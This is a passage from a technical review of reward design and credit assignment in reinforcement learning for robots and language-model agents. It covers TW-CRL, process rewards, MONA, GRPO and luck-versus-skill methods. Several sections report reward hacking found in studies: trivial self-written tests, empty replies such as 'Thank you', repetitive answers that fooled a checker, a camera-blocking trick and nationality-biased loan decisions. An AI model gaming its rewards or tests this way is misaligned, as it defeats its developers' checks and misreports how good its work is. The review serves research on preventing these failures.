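The correction works if the agent keeps receiving penalties while it is stuck. In the appendix, the penalty for a step before the goal is 1 for the first step, 2 for the second and so on. If a stuck agent keeps receiving these penalties until the tenth step, failure adds 52 points. The safe route then has a lower average penalty whenever the risky one fails more than about 6% of the time. But no training episode goes from the stuck state to the goal, so the data can't supply the distance between them. Whether the agent avoids the risk therefore depends on what number the network happens to produce for two states that never appeared together in training.

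The experiments provide good evidence for summing distances but none about gambles. A robot hand trained with summed distances learned to turn a valve by 180 degrees in eight hours, guided by ten choices from a human operator. In a simulated version of the task, an agent that simply moved to reduce its distance failed to learn. The simulated environments were deterministic, though, and Hartikainen and colleagues say they don't fully understand why summing helped in them.

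### Learning from failed episodes

Failures are also the natural source of data about states that a successful expert avoids. *TW-CRL* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) addresses trap states, from which an agent can never reach the goal. A robot that has knocked an object off a table is in a trap state if it can't pick the object up again. The environment gives no explicit penalty for entering a trap state, and successful demonstrations never show one.

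TW-CRL starts with successful demonstrations and adds the agent's own successes and failures during training. It labels each state $+w(t)$ if the episode succeeded and $-w(t)$ if it failed. The weight $w(t)$ rises from 0 at the start of the episode to 1 at the end, because later states are more likely to be the goal or a trap. A network learns to predict these labels, and its predictions serve as per-step rewards.

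Li and colleagues compared TW-CRL with other methods in two mazes with traps. The table shows average final returns over five runs.

| Method | Uses failed episodes | First maze | Second maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| TW-CRL | Yes | 253 | 201 |
| SASR | Yes | 196 | 64 |
| AIRL | No | 160 | 49 |
| GAIL | No | 159 | 114 |
| MaxEnt IRL | No | 130 | 78 |

TW-CRL has an advantage over the last three methods because it also learns which of the agent's episodes succeeded. SASR uses information about success too, adjusting rewards according to past success rates, so TW-CRL's lead over SASR is more informative. It suggests that the way TW-CRL uses failures also matters. In a separate test, TW-CRL learned more slowly and reached slightly lower final performance when Li and colleagues gave it only successes or only failures.

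Maps of the learned rewards help explain the difference. GAIL, AIRL and MaxEnt IRL gave high rewards only to states on the demonstrated route, so they did not distinguish traps from harmless detours. TW-CRL gave the traps low rewards and let the agent find shortcuts that were not in the demonstrations.

The labels count an episode that merely ran out of time as a failure, so its last state gets the same label as a real trap. They also record whether an episode failed but not how badly. On RiskyPath, $s_2$ and $s_3$ would receive rewards of roughly equal size and opposite sign, and $s_1$ would receive almost nothing because the agent passes through it early. The agent would take the safe route at even odds, but it would switch to the shortcut once the chance of success exceeded about 88%, even though the shortcut is worth taking only above 99.75%.

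## Step scores and whole-answer scores in language models

TW-CRL turns the result of a whole episode into scores for single states. Developers who train language models to reason similarly choose whether to score every step of an answer or only the finished answer.

### Process and outcome rewards

A language model solves a maths problem by writing a series of steps. The state is the question plus everything written so far, and the action is the next step. An outcome reward is one score for the finished answer, such as 1 if it matches the known solution and 0 if it doesn't. A process reward is a score for each step, usually from a process reward model (PRM), a second neural network trained to predict whether a step is correct.

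In 2023, Lightman and colleagues had people check each reasoning step in a set of solutions and trained a process reward model (PRM) on their judgements. It did about 8% better than a model trained only on final answers, according to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). The PRM only judged candidate solutions in that work, whereas in reinforcement learning the model that writes the answers also adapts to the scores, including any mistakes in them.

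The two kinds of reward enter training differently. With process rewards, the usual credit for a step is its own score plus the discounted scores of all later steps. With an outcome reward, a common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used to train a reasoning model. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and gives answer $i$ the advantage

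$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Every word in an answer shares that answer's advantage, so training also reinforces useless or mistaken steps in correct answers.

### Crediting an answer by its worst step

Suppose a PRM gives these scores to two answers, each with three steps:

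| Answer | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polished, with a fatal last step | 0.9, 0.9, −0.8 | 1.0 | −0.8 |
| Plain but sound | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The first answer, which contains the fatal step, ranks higher by sum but lower by minimum. Adding another polished sentence with a score of 0.9 would raise its sum to 1.9 without fixing that step, but its minimum would stay at −0.8.

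The sum gives the three steps of the polished answer credits of 1.0, 0.1 and −0.8, without discounting and before the algorithm subtracts a baseline. Training then makes the opening more likely and the attempted solution less likely, so the model can improve its score by writing openings without solving anything.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, identify this as the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs, meaning behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designer didn't want. They instead maximise the expected minimum of the step scores. Every step up to and including the worst one receives the worst score as its credit, and later steps receive 0. In the polished answer, all three steps get −0.8. To avoid rewriting the training code, they multiply each score by a weight:

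$$r_i^*=\frac{\exp(-r_i/T)}{\sum_j\exp(-r_j/T)}\,r_i.$$

When $T$ is small, nearly all the weight falls on the worst step, and the ordinary sum of the new scores is close to the minimum. Each step's weight depends on the scores of all the others, so the sum scores the whole answer, even though it is built from step scores. It can reject an answer for one bad step, which a sum of fixed step scores can do only if the penalty for that step is large enough.

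For the experiments, Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K, a dataset of human judgements of single steps. They then trained three Qwen models, which are openly available language models, on about 8,000 maths problems. These are the average scores on five maths benchmarks for the 7-billion-parameter maths model:

| Reward used in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 39.5 |
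| Step scores, summed | About 30 |
| Step scores, minimum | 49.3 |
| Checked final answers | 48.3 |
| Step scores, minimum, plus checked answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3 |

The version that summed step scores collapsed at training step 25, and the table gives its score at training step 80. Adding checked answers for a tenth of the problems did not prevent this. Because the version that took the minimum step score used the same process reward model (PRM), this is strong evidence that the way of combining the scores caused the collapse.

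The ranking of the other methods is less secure. The five benchmark scores listed for the minimum alone average 48.3, not 49.3, which would tie it with checked answers. Nearly all of the combined method's lead comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where it scored 82.5 and both alternatives scored 60. It also came first with the other two Qwen models, but by two to four points. Step scores had a clearer benefit for training speed, since runs that used them reached the same accuracy on one benchmark in only about 30% of the training steps.

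Using the minimum step score delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. In the run without checked answers, accuracy fell sharply at step 270 while the PRM's score kept rising. The model had learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The PRM gave these replies high scores because it scores each step without access to what follows. Taking the minimum doesn't penalise a reply whose only step is harmless, and it may even favour short replies, because adding steps can never raise a minimum. Checked answers solved this problem because such replies are never correct.

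Automatic answer checking can fail too. In another run, with the process rewards doubled, the model began producing long, repetitive answers that the checker marked as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. The PRM also failed to detect the repetition because its training data contained nothing like it.

### Step-level scores and learned scores

DeepSeek-AI gives three reasons for not using PRMs in its reasoning model. First, steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, judging whether an intermediate step is correct is difficult, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels are hard to collect at scale. Third, a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more computing power and complicates the process. DeepSeek-AI found PRMs good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but decided that their benefit in large-scale training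 was too small to justify the extra computation. It also cautions that its failed attempts don't show the approach can't work.

Only the first two reasons are specific to scoring steps. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek-AI avoided all learned reward models, including those that score whole answers, and used fixed rules, such as checking a number against the known solution or running code against test cases. For general requests, where no such rule exists, it used a learned score for whole answers, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because it had found that longer use may lead to reward hacking.

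Comparing a PRM with a checked final answer therefore changes both the unit being scored and the reliability of the scorer. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) rates outcome reward models as the most resistant to hacking and warns that step scores encourage wordy, empty steps. But it attributes the resistance of outcome models to their reliance on verified answers, which many tasks don't have. Learned scores for whole answers also have well-known faults. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) lists inflated scores for long answers and for agreeing with the user, and notes that PRMs have been studied less. DeepSeek's experience is good evidence for using a reliable check when one exists, but weaker evidence that whole-answer scores are safer when both scorers are learned.

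### Foresighted approval in place of later rewards

Step scores can also prevent reward hacking if the agent stops working towards later ones. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method whose name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Instead of the expected return, a MONA agent maximises only

$$r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The foresight comes from the overseer, so the agent has no incentive to take a step merely because it sets up a reward later. The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an undesired strategy gets a high return through at least two steps that wouldn't be enough separately.

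In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to solve it. Another language model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The score for the code depended mainly on how many of those tests it passed. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, followed by code that passed them without solving the full problem. Its measured reward was high, but its code scored low on separate, high-quality tests. Training with MONA led to a lower measured reward but better code.

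Farquhar and colleagues ran both methods with ten random seeds and gave them the same step scores. The methods differed only in whether the reward for the code also counted towards the decision about which tests to write. The starting point was artificial, because Gemini could already solve many of the problems and the prompt told it to act as a bad programmer. Farquhar and colleagues believe this subtly affected its learning. A second task, in which a model summarised loan applications and then decided on them, showed the same pattern. Only ordinary training made the decisions depend on the applicant's nationality.

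The third environment was a small grid with two blocks, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 point for each block it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points per step. The episode is supposed to end when the camera detects the first block falling in. But an agent can push one block in front of the camera and then push both into the hole. The second point outweighs the step penalty if this takes fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, but fully myopic agents didn't.

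The approval in the grid came from the value function of a policy that already behaved as intended, which a real overseer wouldn't have. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval, the agents had to plan further ahead to complete the task. Even with large errors, some planning horizon was long enough for the agent to perform well but too short to discover the camera trick.

Approval has to come from judging the action, not from observing its consequences. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried computing approval by having a frozen model finish the episode and using the resulting reward. The hacking returned because the agent learned to write summaries that influenced the frozen model.

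This requirement also prevents luck from affecting the score. An overseer who rates the shortcut on RiskyPath before seeing where it leads gives lucky and unlucky attempts the same rating, as does a rater who judges by regret. The agent then learns from the overseer's estimate of the risk, so an overseer who thought the shortcut was safe would train the agent to take it.

MONA can't prevent hacks that need only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. MONA also prevents the agent from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand, and Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for current systems. Like the worst-step rule, MONA keeps the step scores and changes how later scores affect earlier steps. In both studies, the damage came from adding up the scores that followed a step.

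### Learning from totals

A developer may also prefer step scores because they seem to contain more information. If an answer with 20 steps is wrong, the outcome doesn't reveal which step failed. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, show that this matters less than one might expect. They consider a fixed set of $n$ recorded trajectories with $H$ steps each. With process supervision, the learner sees the reward for every step, and with outcome supervision it sees only the total. From the totals, it can look for the step rewards $\hat r$ whose sums fit best, by ordinary least squares. For any policy $\pi$, the error in its estimated expected return is then, up to a constant factor and with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

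$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions under consideration, which must include the true one, and returns lie between 0 and 1. The coverage coefficient $C(\pi)$ is the largest factor by which $\pi$ visits any state-action pair more often than the policy that produced the data. Learning from totals therefore needs no more data than learning from step rewards, up to a polynomial factor in the number of steps. That factor can still be large, since under this bound trajectories four times as long require 64 times as much data for the same accuracy.

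The bound depends on how well the data cover single state-action pairs, which is surprising because the scores apply to whole trajectories. Suppose an agent makes 20 choices between two actions, the state records only how many choices it has made, and the data come from random choices. A policy that always picks the first action visits each of its state-action pairs twice as often as the random policy does. The bound uses this factor of 2, even though the policy produces its one trajectory about a million times as often as the random policy does.

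When a language model writes text, data cover state-action pairs no better than whole trajectories, because the state contains everything written so far and the last pair therefore identifies the entire answer. The theorem still holds, but learning from step rewards and learning from whole-answer rewards face the same coverage problem, and both may be hard if the policy writes very different answers from those in the data. The theorem concerns estimated returns, so a learner can attribute an error to the wrong step and still rank policies correctly.

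Jia and colleagues also examine step scores derived from outcomes. A developer can let the model finish an answer many times from a given point and count how often it succeeds, which estimates $Q$, the chance of success after a step. Using $Q$ directly as a process reward can mislead the model. If an answer has a 90% chance of success, every empty sentence that leaves that chance unchanged adds another 0.9 to the total reward. The advantage, $Q-V$, subtracts $V$, the chance of success before the step, so an empty sentence adds 0. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantages of any policy, not just the optimal one, can serve as process rewards without changing which policy is best.

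This appears to conflict with the finding that outcome-based approval brings back reward hacking, but the two results start from different assumptions. Jia and colleagues take the outcome reward as correct and ask how to learn from it efficiently, while Farquhar and colleagues assume that it has flaws an agent could exploit. Step scores from repeated attempts are based on the outcome reward, so any flaws in that reward carry over to them.

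### Failures that all score zero

A language model agent that uses search engines, databases or other tools can get different results from the same action. Its reward is usually very coarse. In *AdaStep* (2026), the agent receives 1 at the end if it succeeded and 0 otherwise. *TrajEvolve* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also uses a reward of 0 or 1.

Suppose an agent can repair a customer's account in two ways. A script works 95% of the time and wipes the account the other 5%. A manual method works 90% of the time and otherwise leaves the account unchanged. A pass-or-fail reward gives the script an average of 0.95 and the manual method 0.90, so training favours the script. But if a success scores 1, a harmless failure 0 and a wiped account below −1, the manual method has the higher average.

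Giving a wiped account a score of, say, −20 lowers the script's average return to −0.05, but GRPO removes most of the information about the size of the penalty when it divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group with seven successes and one wiped account, the advantages are 0.38 for each success and −2.65 for the wiped account, exactly the same as with seven successes and one harmless failure. The size of the penalty affects the advantages only in groups that contain successes, harmless failures and wiped accounts together.

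Those groups are too rare to change the outcome here. For an agent that uses each method half the time, with groups of eight, the average advantage is about 0.04 for the script and −0.04 for the manual method even as the penalty grows without limit, so training would still move towards the script. Subtracting the group's mean without dividing by its standard deviation keeps the size of the penalty, and the manual method then has a much higher average advantage than the script.

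### Luck and skill in agents

Luck causes a second problem for agents. Under GRPO's shared credit, luck in an episode can raise the credit given to a poor decision or lower the credit given to a good one. These errors tend to cancel over many episodes, so luck mostly slows learning. With MaxEnt IRL or a policy conditioned on high returns, however, luck leads the learner to favour gambles no matter how much data it has.

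*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) counts 56 core methods for assigning credit in language models, at levels from single words to whole teams of agents. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps GRPO's credit for the whole trajectory and adds more only for selected decisions. Other methods score every step. According to *TRCA* (2026), those scores can come from human labels or repeated attempts, which both take a lot of resources, or from analysing completed episodes in hindsight, which may depend on successful episodes that are scarce early in training.

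A few studies try to separate luck from skill. In *Same Luck, Different Choice*, Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026) address the luck that comes from an agent's own behaviour. A language model chooses each word at random according to its probabilities, so an agent that makes the same decision twice may succeed once and fail once because of what it writes later. To judge a decision, their method replaces it with an alternative and continues the episode with the same random numbers as before. If the decision made no difference, the second episode usually ends like the first, whereas an independent second attempt might end differently by chance.

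They tested this on a search agent that answers questions. To measure how well each method assigned credit, they estimated the true effect of 1,036 decisions, using 128 attempts for each. The table shows how often each method gave credit with the wrong sign to decisions with a noticeable effect.

| Method | Basis of the credit | Wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Result of the whole episode | 31.8% |
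| CRR | One alternative with new random numbers | 21.7% |
| VinePPO | New attempts from before and after the step | 18.6% |
| TWICE (Surio and colleagues) | One alternative with the same random numbers | 6.9% |

The better credit also improved the agent's answers. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with the shared random numbers answered an average of 42.7% of questions correctly across seven question sets, compared with 40.3% for CRR with the same amount of extra computation and 37.4% for GRPO. The search tool always returned the same passages for the same query, so nearly all the randomness came from the agent. When Surio and colleagues randomly replaced 30% of the passages, their method still beat CRR by 1.7 points. The method's main limitation is that the tools must allow exact replay, which live web searches don't unless the results are stored.

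Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, studies luck in the environment. An agent based on a 2-billion-parameter model handles customer requests in a simulated office, where a quarter of eligible tool calls go wrong. If $\omega$ stands for the schedule of faults and $R$ for the reward, the luck share is

$$\lambda=\frac{\operatorname{Var}_\omega\big(\mathbb{E}[R\mid\omega]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(R)},$$

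the part of the variation in reward that the schedule explains. It was between 0.33 and 0.38 before training and between 0.44 and 0.53 afterwards. The rest isn't pure skill, because it includes how well the agent copes with particular faults.

Sakib gives all eight attempts in a group the same schedule of tool faults, so that no attempt looks better just because its tools worked. Agents trained this way succeeded on 66.8% of the final test tasks, compared with 61.8% for agents trained with independent faults. But the result missed Sakib's main preregistered criterion, which required faster learning in all three pairs of training runs, because one pair showed a slight difference in the other direction. Sharing the faults also meant that the agent learned nothing from more than half of the groups, because all eight attempts received the same reward. With independent faults, this happened in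 about 13% of groups.

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) tests the distinction with a toy task. The agent's first action leads to one of two branches. In the first, its last action, about 100 steps later, decides the reward. In the second, it gets a reward half the time, whatever it does. A good method should give the last action no credit in the second branch, and the proposed method gives it none. Agents trained with methods that can't carry credit back over so many steps tend to settle for the second branch, because its reward arrives almost immediately.

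A method that identifies important steps doesn't necessarily identify luck. Wen and colleagues test whether a step in a successful episode was necessary by removing it, along with any later steps it made possible, and replaying the rest. This helps find wasted steps, but a gamble that paid off would count as necessary if the task could not have succeeded without it. Assigning credit more finely can also produce worse results than sharing it equally. In the noisy domain studied in *AEL* (2026), equal sharing scored 2.13, while two more elaborate schemes scored −0.07 and −0.53 after the researchers had fixed bugs in the credit system.

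In their main experiments, Surio and colleagues and Sakib both score each episode as a success or a failure. With that reward, more accurate credit assignment would only help an account-repair agent learn faster to use the risky script.
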